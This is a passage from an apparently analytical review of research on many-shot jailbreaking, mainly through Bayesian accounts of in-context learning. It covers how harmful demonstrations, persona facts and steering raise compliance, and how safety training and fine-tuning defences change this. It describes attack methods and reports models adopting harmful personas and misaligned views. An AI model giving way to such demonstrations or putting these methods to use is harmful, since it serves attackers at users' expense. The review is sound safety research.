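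Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open chat model. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each built around a persona, which is a character or disposition that the model can imitate. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona answers yes to half of its questions and no to the other half, so the model could not succeed just by learning to agree.

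They combined the demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on answers that match the persona and on answers that do not. If a persona corresponds to a direction in the activations, moving a distance m along it should add a constant multiple of m to the log-odds, whatever the input:

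log posterior odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Setting this to zero gives the crossover point, the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the running example, steering that adds 3 nats in favor of compliance lowers the crossover from 38 demonstrations to 18. Steering by 3 nats against compliance raises it to 67.

The formula has four adjustable parameters and fit the data very closely. Each persona had 725 data points, one for each combination of 25 numbers of demonstrations (from 0 to 128) and 29 steering strengths. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. Overall correlations for other models were 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.96 on a task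 in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news.

These numbers are less impressive as a test of how evidence accumulates, because the held-out data were steering strengths, usually three neighboring ones at a time, and the fit always included inputs of every length. The result shows that the formula can fill in a missing steering strength, but not that someone who had measured only up to 16 demonstrations could have predicted what happens at 128, which is what a developer would want to know. Correlation can also be high despite prediction errors when most curves run from near 0 to near 1.

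The fitted parameters also differ a lot between models and tasks. Llama 3.1 70B took on the personas after only a few demonstrations, while the swapped labels required many more. The formula describes each case once it has been fitted, but the account does not predict that a larger model should need fewer examples.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior. A constant piece of extra evidence would have the same effect on the log-odds, so this interpretation is partly a choice of words. The testable claim is that the effects of steering and demonstrations add, so a given amount of steering shifts the log-odds by the same number of nats after 5 demonstrations as after 50. This held for moderate steering, but stronger steering broke the pattern and moved the answers toward chance. In one other model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

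Still, the additivity is the study's best evidence. It connects a quantity inside the network to one in the prompt, and it does not result from the choice of a flexible curve. An S-shaped compliance curve does not by itself imply additivity.

### From yes-or-no answers to refusals

Safety training targets harmful answers directly, but it suppresses unpleasant opinions mostly as a side effect. A formula that works for persona questions therefore might not work for refusals.

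Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, applied the same log-odds argument to harmful requests. They tested seven models that accept both images and text, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 harmful demonstrations. In every model, harmful answers became more common with each increase in demonstrations. In the text tests, the rate rose from 11% to 47% for GPT-5.4 and from 37% to 72% for the small Qwen3-VL-2B. The attacks also deliberately distorted the images or text, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about the effect of ordinary demonstrations.

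The Bayesian account predicts the direction of the change, but so does every other account. The size of the steps is more informative. For GPT-5.4, the first four demonstrations added about 1.2 nats to the log-odds, and the next eight together added about 0.8. If each demonstration provided the same amount of evidence, the next eight would have added twice as much as the first four. Zhang and colleagues allow for this shrinking effect by subtracting a penalty for each pair of similar demonstrations. This term cannot be literally correct for long inputs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of demonstrations. With any fixed average penalty per pair, extra demonstrations would eventually make the model safer.

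The mixed inputs allow a rough estimate of how strong harmful and safe demonstrations are as evidence. In all seven models, when two of eight demonstrations were harmful and six showed safe behavior, the rate of harmful answers in the image tests was within two percentage points of the rate with no demonstrations. If the two kinds cancel at that ratio, a harmful demonstration carries about three times as much evidence as a safe one. This makes sense if a compliant assistant still refuses fairly often but a refusing one hardly ever complies, because a refusal is then weak evidence of which kind of assistant is answering.

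Anthropic's published compliance rates for Claude 2.0 are a harder test. For all four categories of harmful request, going from 32 to 64 demonstrations increased the log-odds of compliance more than going from 64 to 128. For deception, the first step added 0.9 nats and the second added 0.6. Discounted evidence of the form γN^(1−α) predicts the opposite for any α below 1, because each doubling of N multiplies the accumulated evidence by the same factor and so adds more than the previous doubling.

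The account could still be correct, because the rates are averages over many requests, and the model needs more demonstrations before it complies with requests it resists more strongly. Averaging over easy and hard requests together stretches out the curve even if each request follows the formula exactly. Bigelow and colleagues report that their own model fits averages better than individual responses, so it is still unclear what happens on a single request. Finding out would require sampling the same request repeatedly at many input lengths.

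The results of Anthropic's defenses are another difficulty for the Bayesian account. On the log-odds scale, the short warning around the input moved Claude 2.0 about 4.3 nats toward refusal, while the 20 examples of refusal moved it only 0.3 nats. The account can fit both results by treating the warning as much stronger evidence, but it doesn't predict this difference. Because it can assign any weight to any text after the fact, it explains less than its formulas suggest.

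### When two hypotheses are too few

All of these formulas compare one compliant hypothesis with one alternative, which Bigelow and colleagues name as a limitation. In their version, the alternative covers every behavior other than the target persona, and its predictions change as demonstrations accumulate. The behaviors that best predict the demonstrations gain weight within that group, so each new demonstration favors the target less.

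A third hypothesis can stop the rise altogether. Suppose an assistant that complies with every harmful request has a prior of 1 in 10,000, and an assistant that complies only with the kind of request shown has a prior of 1 in 1,000. Both predict the demonstrations equally well, so adding more demonstrations doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. On a different kind of harmful request, compliance levels off at 1 in 11, or 9%. A plateau like the one Xhonneux and colleagues found in Llama models is therefore compatible with Bayesian inference, though not with the two-hypothesis formula if the compliant assistant always complies.

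Zhang and colleagues produce a plateau more simply, by giving each hypothesis its own rate of harmful answers. The observed rate moves from one to the other as evidence accumulates. If the rate is only 30% even under the harmful hypothesis, compliance levels off at 30%. *Belief or Circuitry?* also uses separate rates before and after the transition. Separate rates make the formula more realistic, but each one is another number to fit, and a model with a free starting level, ending level, prior, strength and discount can match almost any S-shaped curve.

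Some direct evidence supports two modes. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations from Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of demonstrations and checked how many clusters best described them. They used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls with a better fit and rises with extra parameters. Two clusters scored 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one and 100,323 for three. But the researchers had varied the inputs between safe and harmful, so the two clusters may only reflect that contrast. The clusters also need not correspond to hypotheses about how the assistant behaves, and the result comes from one model.

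With more than two hypotheses, how far compliance spreads depends on the priors. *Belief or Circuitry?* proposes that more complex hypotheses have lower priors. An assistant that complies with everything is arguably simpler to describe than one that complies only on certain subjects. If that reversed the priors in the example above, so that general compliance started out ten times more probable than narrow compliance, the same demonstrations would bring the probability of complying with a different kind of request to 91% instead of 9%.

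## Whether safety training changes the starting odds or the response to evidence

The Bayesian formulas have one term for the prior and another for the evidence, and safety training could change either. It could make compliance less probable initially without changing what the model learned in pretraining about how a compliant assistant writes. Or it could change that knowledge, or reduce how strongly each demonstration counts in favor of compliance. A lower prior only increases the number of demonstrations needed before compliance becomes more likely than refusal, while a weaker response to demonstrations could increase that number much more or prevent the shift altogether.

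### A law with separate terms

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that keeps these possibilities apart and fitted it to models before and after tuning. It predicts how probable the next example of a behavior is once the model has read n of them. For two hypotheses, the behavior and its rival, it is

p(next example) = [ρ·P^(En+1) + (1 − ρ)·Q^(En+1)] / [ρ·P^(En) + (1 − ρ)·Q^(En)]

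- ρ is the prior probability of the behavior.
- P, the in-distribution probability, is how probable the example is if the behavior is the right hypothesis. For harmful requests, it is the chance of the compliant reply once the model has fully settled on a compliant assistant.
- Q is the probability of the same example under the rival hypothesis.
- E is the efficiency, the number of Bayesian updates that one example is worth. It is there because an example has many tokens and some examples are more informative than others. (Arora and colleagues call it K, which is also the usual letter for the floor of the power law.)

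The extra 1 in the upper exponents stands for the example that comes next. As before, evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, and each example contributes E·ln(P/Q):

log posterior odds = ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)] + n·E·ln(P/Q)

As the posterior rises, the predicted probability moves from near Q toward P.

Suppose that the prior is 1 in 10,000, P is 0.9, Q is 0.001 and E is 0.05, so that each demonstration adds 0.34 nats. Changing one term at a time gives these results:

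| Change made by training | Demonstrations until compliance is the likelier hypothesis | Probability the curve approaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 27 | 90% |
| Prior cut to 1 in 1,000,000 | about 41 | 90% |
| Efficiency halved | about 54 | 90% |
| P cut to 0.4 | about 31 | 40% |

A lower prior shifts the whole curve by 14 demonstrations without changing its shape. Lower efficiency stretches the curve, so the delay grows with how far the model's behavior has to change. A lower P caps the curve, and if the cap is 40%, demonstrations never outweigh the training in the strict sense.

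Anthropic found that ordinary safety training raises the intercept of the power law but leaves the exponent unchanged. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that training changes only the prior, because a higher intercept multiplies the number of demonstrations needed, whereas a lower prior adds a fixed number to it.

The derivation assumes that all n examples are identical, so the probability of a run of examples is a single number raised to a power. This is where the exponents come from. With varied examples, the formula would have to average over every possible run, and that average doesn't simplify in the same way. Arora and colleagues point out that other scaling laws for average behavior make the same assumption. The assumption is still odd if taken literally, because an exact repeat of a message hardly affected the models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. The efficiency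 term helps only a little, since it rescales every example by the same factor. Unlike the discount used by Bigelow and colleagues, it cannot make the fiftieth example count for less than the first.

### Tuning small models toward one source

Nobody knows the true prior of a commercial model, so fits to such models cannot show whether the terms measure what their names suggest. Arora and colleagues therefore began by training small transformers, with 8 to 114 million parameters, on synthetic text whose composition they knew. The text was an equal mixture from five hidden Markov models, the kind of data that Xie and colleagues had used. Each prompt joined short sequences from one of the five, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the correct last token of each sequence. Models with one or two layers did not learn in context.

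In the larger models, the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be for an equal mixture. Longer examples gave higher efficiency, which also makes sense. Both results are a reason to take the parameters seriously, at least in this setting.

The quality of the fit is a weaker argument. Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law, a bounded version of it that levels off at both ends, and an S-shaped logistic curve with no theory behind it. On the complete curves, all four formulas had a typical error of just under 3% of the average probability.

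When Arora and colleagues fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did best, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the power law and 8.1% for the logistic curve. The advantage disappeared when they fitted the first 10%, where the power law averaged 4.2% and the Bayesian law 4.4%. It also depended on reducing the number of free parameters. The full Bayesian law has a separate probability for every pair of sources, and they tied many of these together. Without the tying, the error was 18%, the worst of any version. The good forecasts therefore seem to come more from having few parameters than from Bayes' rule.

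To imitate safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on text from one of the five sources, with the other four representing unwanted behavior. The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 1% to 100% of the text in five passes through the pretraining data. Small amounts of tuning changed the prior a lot but barely changed the in-distribution probabilities. The prior jumped to the favored source once tuning passed a threshold, rather than shifting steadily. This threshold was higher for larger models, so they needed more tuning before the unwanted sources lost their prior probability.

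With enough tuning, the in-distribution probabilities of the four unwanted sources fell too. A long run of examples could still lead the model to identify the text as coming from an unwanted source, but the model predicted that text less well than before. Supervised tuning can therefore damage the model's knowledge of a source as well as lower the source's prior, and which effect dominates depends on the amount of tuning.

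By contrast, training with DPO lowered the in-distribution probabilities of all five sources, including the favored one, even with at most a tenth as much data. Each training pair had preferred text from the favored source and rejected text from one of the others. All five probabilities probably fell because DPO rewards a gap between the preferred and rejected text, and that gap can widen while both become less probable. Real preference training contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer to the same request, which is a much narrower difference, so it might cause fewer unintended changes.

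These readings become less reliable as the tuning gets heavier. The Bayesian law's average error rose from about 3% with the least supervised tuning to about 11% with the most, and the other formulas did no better. DPO had a similar effect. The evidence that heavy tuning changes knowledge therefore comes from curves that the law fits poorly, although a change in the prior alone would not easily explain a direct loss of accuracy on the unwanted sources.

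Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, reached a compatible result on another artificial task. Their small transformers predicted yes-or-no labels for 16 ordered positions. A simple threshold rule usually generated the labels, but sometimes a richer rule did, and the models had to detect this from their failed predictions. After further training, the models were slow to take up the richer rule. Li and colleagues traced this to the training data, which changed the prior, and the training objective, which changed how sharp the predictions were, meaning how close to 0 or 1. The lost response could still be read from the models' internal activations and was largely recoverable. The experiments did not involve refusals, but they complicate the interpretation of a curve, because a change in sharpness can look like a change in how the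 model responds to evidence.

### What tuning did to Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues then fitted the formulas to seven tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested the models on two sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, three sets of personality questions, and harmful requests from HarmBench preceded by harmful demonstrations. They filled each model's input, up to about 8,000 tokens, and discarded the last tenth because many models got worse there.

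Overall, the average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the ordinary power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's error was significantly lower than the Bayesian law's.

The Bayesian formula fits no better than its rivals, so its fit cannot establish that models learn by Bayes' rule, and Arora and colleagues say they have not proven this. They make a stronger claim about Anthropic's toy model, in which simple averaging produces a power law. They argue that the toy model must be wrong about how real models work because formulas that level off at both ends fit better. The difference in fit, 0.164 versus 0.168, is very weak evidence for that conclusion.

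The averages also hide that the Bayesian law was least accurate on the harmful requests, which test the behavior that safety training targets. Its error there ranged from 19% to 121% of the average probability, depending on the model, with a mean of 62%, and the other formulas were about as bad. On the personality questions, the law's error ranged from 1% to 11%.

The researchers compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see what tuning had changed. The instruct model started with a lower prior for harmful answers and for the three unpleasant personas, but with enough demonstrations the posterior still rose to its maximum. They concluded that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge", perhaps because it uses so little computation compared with pretraining.

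Their own fitted values, printed in an appendix, don't support the word "merely":

| Test | Efficiency, base | Efficiency, instruct | In-distribution probability, base | In-distribution probability, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |

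(The ranges cover answers that express the trait and answers that reject it.)

Every term changed after tuning. On harmful requests, the efficiency more than doubled and the in-distribution probability fell by half. On the personality questions, the efficiency fell and the in-distribution probability rose. The efficiency alone does not determine how quickly the model updates, because the evidence from each demonstration also depends on the ratio of P to Q. But if tuning had altered only the prior, the two columns in each pair would roughly match.

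The rise of the posterior is also not much of a finding, because in this formula the posterior must approach 1 whenever P is larger than Q and the efficiency is above zero, however the model was trained. Developers care about the predicted probability, which approaches P, and P is 0.39 for harmful requests in the instruct model. Taken literally, the fit implies that tuning lowered the ceiling on the probability of the measured reply from 85% to 39%, even with unlimited demonstrations. That would be lasting protection, which the conclusion says tuning fails to give.

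That reading is also doubtful because of what the researchers measured. To avoid running a compute-heavy refusal classifier, they gave every harmful demonstration the same opening phrase and recorded the probability of that phrase at the start of the next reply. A model can raise this probability just by copying a phrase it has seen dozens of times. It can also comply using different words, so the true compliance rate could be well above the measured ceiling. The data determine the ceiling only if the curve has leveled off within 8,000 tokens.

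The claim that tuning changes only the prior is well supported for light tuning of small synthetic models, and real safety training is also light in the sense that it uses much less data than pretraining. For Llama 3.1, the claim is plausible but unproven. Demonstrations can bring harmful answers back in a tuned model, so training did not erase the ability to write them, but it may have changed that ability or the model's sensitivity to examples of it.

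### Training on the demonstrations themselves

All of this concerns ordinary tuning, which rarely includes long runs of harmful demonstrations. Training that does include them might teach a model to respond to them differently. When Anthropic tried such training, only the intercept changed. The researchers said an effective solution would have to reduce the slope or raise the floor of the curve, and left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could do it.

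Ackerman and Panickssery report that it can. They fine-tuned all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass over about 4,000 examples. Many of these contained a run of demonstrations in which the assistant insulted the user (8 to 65 demonstrations) or answered harmful questions (8 to 49), followed by a final reply in which it behaved properly. The loss covered only the final reply, so the model was not trained to produce the bad behavior before it.

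In half of the runs, the demonstrations used the model's official role markers. In the other half, they appeared inside the user's message with improvised markers, as they would if a company stripped the official ones from user input. The training set also contained ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles that a model can solve only by learning from the examples in its input.

Two AI judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, then rated replies after the longest runs of demonstrations that fit, which was 48 for most tests. With official markers, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 4% to 98% on the insult test. On three sets of harmful requests, it rose from 55% to 98%, 71% to 99%, and 79% to 96%. Two of these sets were not used in the training.

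The likelihood curves changed too. The table below covers the runs with improvised markers. The slope is how much the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood changes each time the number of demonstrations doubles. A negative slope means that the inappropriate reply becomes more likely as demonstrations are added.

| Test | Slope, untuned | Slope, tuned | Intercept, untuned | Intercept, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
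| Harmful requests, set used in training | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | +0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | +0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

This is close to the reverse of Anthropic's result. The intercepts barely moved, while three of the four slopes went from negative to slightly positive. With official markers, the slope on the insult test went from −0.013 to +0.001. A straight-line fit has no term for a floor, so the flattening could reflect a raised floor instead of a smaller exponent, though either would count as a success by Anthropic's standard.

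Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the improvised markers in their training data. They say that without those examples, the tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set.

The lengths tested may matter as much. Anthropic tested its supervised version on runs up to three times as long as those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful demonstrations and tested on up to 48, so they never tested beyond the training lengths. The two results are compatible if this kind of training protects a model at the lengths it covers but protects it less at longer ones.

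Ackerman and Panickssery say the slope might turn negative again in longer inputs. They think this is unlikely because Anthropic saw no change in slope with hundreds of demonstrations, but that observation comes mostly from models without the special training. If the slope does turn negative, they suggest training on longer runs, which might work but would cost more.

On the first set of harmful requests, the slope stayed negative even within the tested range. The researchers projected that the tuned model would begin to comply with these requests after about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times this model's context window but a small fraction of many current models' windows. For these requests, the training delayed compliance, much as a lower prior would.

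The Bayesian account can naturally describe the flat slopes. In ordinary text, an assistant that has complied 40 times is unlikely to then refuse. Training on recoveries teaches the model that this can happen, giving it a hypothesis that predicts the harmful demonstrations as well as the compliant hypothesis does but predicts a refusal at the end. More demonstrations therefore don't change the odds that training set between the two hypotheses. If this is right, the training changed what the demonstrations are evidence for, rather than erasing the model's knowledge of harmful answers or simply lowering their prior. Nobody has tested this interpretation on the tuned model.

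A side experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery fits this explanation. They also computed the loss on some of the inappropriate replies in the demonstrations, to make the model distinguish more sharply between the false assistant and itself. This flattened the slopes very effectively, even though it trained the model to predict bad replies. They did not take it further, because the model might also have been learning the bad behavior.

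The tuning showed little sign of damaging in-context learning in general, which Anthropic had worried a defense against harmful demonstrations would do. The tuned and untuned models performed virtually identically on a task that required them to work out from up to 64 examples how to label the digits in a string as odd or even. The tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and its score on a standard conversation test hardly changed (7.73 against 7.85 out of 10).

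In long harmless conversations, the judges did prefer the untuned model, choosing its reply in more than half of the pairs and the tuned model's in about a fifth, apparently because the tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The digit task is also an easy test for the tuned model, because the training set included number puzzles to protect that ability. A harder test would be whether the tuned model still picks up a tone or an opinion from harmless demonstrations, which is closer to what the training suppressed.

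Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, append a fixed example of a refusal after the user's request without changing the weights, so we cannot learn from their method what training does to the slope. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to give a disguised harmful request, such as one wrapped in role-play, the same refusal that the plain request would get. It used 100 requests for training and another 100 for testing, all of them single reworded requests rather than runs of demonstrations.

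If that invariance extended to demonstrations, it would flatten the curve directly, because the model would no longer treat the text before a harmful request as evidence about how to answer it. The model would have to learn this invariance only for harmful requests, since demonstrations are supposed to change its answers on harmless tasks.

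## What a model takes the demonstrations to show

The Bayesian formulas count each harmful demonstration as evidence for compliance, but a run of such demonstrations fits several descriptions. The assistant in the text complies with everything. It complies with harmful requests in particular. It is a certain kind of character, perhaps one who doesn't care about harm. And its replies may share a format, such as the same opening words. A model could pick up any of these, or several at once, and they lead to different predictions:

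| What the examples convey | Effect of adding benign demonstrations | Effect on questions unrelated to the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with everything | Compliance rises as much as it would with harmful ones | More compliance, but no change in opinions |
| Comply with harmful requests | None | None, unless the question is itself harmful |
| Be this kind of character | Compliance falls if they suggest an ordinary, decent assistant | Opinions and attitudes change too |
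| Use this format | None, unless the format itself expresses agreement | The same layout and opening words, whatever the answer |

If models learned from the demonstrations to comply with everything, any long, harmless conversation would make them less likely to refuse, because every helpful answer in it would count as a demonstration. If they instead learn which character to play, text with no harmful request in it could make them behave badly.

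### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel tested the first two descriptions by putting benign and harmful demonstrations in the same input. They used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. With no demonstrations, GPT-OSS complied with 10.3% of requests, OLMo with 15.7%, Gemma with 22.4% and Llama with 33.8%, so the test set presumably includes many borderline requests.

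Their first experiment held the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied the share that were harmful. That share mattered in Llama, OLMo and Gemma at every total from 4 to 128, so these models had learned more from the demonstrations than to comply with every request.

The GPT-OSS results only partly support Dai and Patel's conclusion that all four models distinguish the two kinds of demonstration. The share had a small but significant effect at most totals when the benign examples were ordinary chat, but no significant effect at any total when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. Because GPT-OSS hardly responds to demonstrations, its results provide little evidence about how it interprets them.

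The second experiment held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. Dai and Patel summarized the results with a regression on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(harmful demonstrations + 1) + β₂·log(benign demonstrations + 1)

The coefficient β₂ measures how benign demonstrations affect compliance. It should be zero if only harmful demonstrations have an effect, and positive if benign ones also encourage compliance. The last column below uses natural logarithms to convert β₂ into the effect of adding 31 benign demonstrations.

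| Model | β₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.03 | 1.12 |

Only OLMo behaved as if the demonstrations had taught it to comply with harmful requests. Examples of an assistant being helpful made Gemma and Llama refuse more. In one condition, with 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. The increase in GPT-OSS's compliance is too small to matter much, since 31 benign demonstrations would raise a compliance rate from 10.3% to about 11.4%.

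Dai and Patel think the benign examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. Their design rules out some simpler explanations. By default they put the benign demonstrations first, so adding more did not push the harmful ones away from the test request. The longer input also cannot easily explain the drop, since the usual worry is that length weakens refusal. The trends were the same with three sources of benign requests: general chat, harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and the rewrites, which kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests. Whether a request was harmful apparently mattered much more than its topic or style.

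The drop in compliance supports the persona reading, but other mechanisms could also produce it. One is simple averaging, as in Anthropic's toy model. Benign examples would dilute the average without the model inferring anything about a character.

In Gemma, the first benign demonstration lowers the log-odds by about 0.14 nats, and 31 together lower them by 0.7. This counts against an assumption in the theorem by Wei and colleagues, that harmful and safe text contain the same requests, so that only the replies are evidence. Under that assumption, a benign demonstration should provide almost no evidence, because a compliant assistant and a cautious one would both answer a harmless question helpfully. The requests themselves seem to be weak evidence of what sort of conversation this is.

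Training can change what a model learns from demonstrations. Dai and Patel repeated the second experiment on earlier versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. After supervised fine-tuning alone, β₂ was +0.09, so 31 benign demonstrations multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.4. After DPO it was −0.01, and it stayed there after the final reinforcement learning stage. This suggests that the supervised model, unlike the later versions, learned something like "comply with everything" from harmless examples, in addition to what it learned from harmful ones.

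Dai and Patel call preference optimization the critical stage, although elsewhere they say only that it coincides with the change. The evidence comes from one model whose developers released the intermediate versions. The preference optimization method, DPO, was also just the next round of training, and another method in its place might have had the same effect.

### Order and format

With 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. Putting the harmful ones first lowered compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo. GPT-OSS's compliance again hardly changed.

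Putting the harmful block in the middle, with 16 benign demonstrations between it and the test request, gave nearly the same rates as putting it first, with 32 in between. The rates seem to depend on whether any harmful examples are close to the request.

All of Dai and Patel's hypotheses make compliance depend only on the two counts, so the order effect means that none of them is complete. The order effect is also a problem for the simple Bayesian formula, as are the order effects that Xie and colleagues found. A Bayesian could reply that the speaker in a text may change partway through, which makes recent examples better evidence. But then old demonstrations should soon stop mattering, whereas Claude 2.0's compliance was still rising between 128 and 205 demonstrations.

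Dai and Patel tested whether models copy format separately from compliance by giving every reply in the demonstrations the same opening. The opening was a neutral label in one version and a phrase signaling willingness in another. With 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful, Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with the neutral label in the first version and 51.5% with the willingness phrase in the second. Gemma used the willingness phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers but in only 0.1% of its refusals.

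In the condition where demonstrations made Llama comply less than usual, it still copied the neutral label nearly all the time, so a model can adopt the format of the examples without becoming more compliant. A theory that models only imitate the surface of the examples can't explain this.

This adds to the doubts about the fits by Arora and colleagues, which relied on a fixed opening phrase and included the same Llama model. If Llama often opens with a willing phrase and then refuses, the probability of that phrase can overstate compliance as well as understate it.

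Dai and Patel interpret Gemma's behavior as refusal overriding everything the model has picked up from the context. They may be right, but a model that had learned a stock refusal would produce the same numbers, because a stock refusal opens with its own set words. The behavior alone doesn't show whether the decision to refuse comes before or after the choice of wording.

Format can also be evidence about how to behave. Adding the willing phrase to the demonstrations raised compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase either makes Gemma more cautious or disrupts how it normally writes when it complies.

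### Narrow examples and broad misbehavior

Mixed demonstrations test only harmful requests. A character should affect a model's answers on other subjects too, and research on fine-tuning gives a reason to test this. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original case, 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment that suggests why. When the same code was framed as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehavior disappeared. Since the code did not change, the difference must come from what the framing implies about why someone would write it.

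*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of spread without any fine-tuning. Narrow examples in the input led models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. With 16, between 1% and 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples.

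About three-quarters of the answers were acceptable even at the top of that range, so the examples did not outweigh safety training in the strict sense. But the spread is hard to explain if the models learned only to comply with harmful requests, because the test questions were not harmful requests. Copying a format would not explain it either.

Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably protect models. Reasoning helped OpenAI's o1 models resist misleading examples, but those models were told to ignore the examples, and reasoning could help them follow that instruction.

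Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between two objectives that models learn, being safe and following the context. A model can usually do both, but examples of bad behavior make the two incompatible, and the model sometimes follows the context instead of staying safe. As this hypothesis predicts, models gave fewer misaligned answers when told to prioritize safety and more when told to prioritize the context.

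The instruction test is weaker support than it looks, because nearly every theory would predict its result. On the Bayesian account, for example, an instruction to put safety first is strong evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. Anthropic's short warning to Claude 2.0 has the same two interpretations.

The conflict hypothesis also doesn't specify what "following the context" means when the examples all concern one subject and the question concerns another. The examples don't show how to answer that question, so the phrase has no definite meaning until the model generalizes from them. The model might generalize to "give harmful advice on this subject", which would not affect the answer, or to "be someone who gives harmful advice", which would. The conflict hypothesis can explain broad misbehavior only if the model makes the second generalization, which is close to a persona.

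### Harmless facts about a harmful person

Berczi, Kim and colleagues went further in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026) by using examples that contained no bad behavior. They gave Llama 3.3 70B question-and-answer pairs containing harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music and his daily habits, none of which identified him on its own. They then asked the model who it was and, in separate conversations, what it thought about unrelated matters. They varied the number of facts and collected 100 answers to each kind of question for each number.

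After about six facts, Llama identified itself as Hitler half the time, and after 15 it did so nearly always. The belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues fits this curve well. The model's opinions changed along with its stated identity. An AI judge scored its answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and the average fell from about 92 to about 53, then to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. The drop was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, because many of them gave the model little opportunity to express the persona.

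None of the examples showed an assistant complying with a harmful request or stating a harmful opinion. Of the four descriptions, only the character one predicts that examples like these would do harm.

Comparing harmful and benign characters can show whether the model is responding to the character or only to the format, a long series of personal questions answered in the first person. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model 32 facts about each of 44 figures, 24 of them harmful and 20 benign. The model took on the harmful identities 93% of the time and the benign ones 97% of the time, but its average alignment score was 11 out of 100 for the harmful figures and 90 for the benign ones. The format and the number of facts were the same, so the difference came from the character.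 The individual scores are rough because there were only six identity answers per figure, but the gap between the averages is very large.

In a later paper covering nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec report the same pattern. Models fully adopted the harmless personas with almost no misalignment, while those given harmful personas expressed the personas' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time.

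*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025) uses even less evidence, in the form of nonsensical but innocuous questions with two possible answers. The questions were identical for every persona and only the answers differed, so each example gave at most one bit of information. Models still inferred the persona and acted on it in safety-related questions, although the examples were unrelated in meaning to the behavior being tested.

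### Which characters a model can reach

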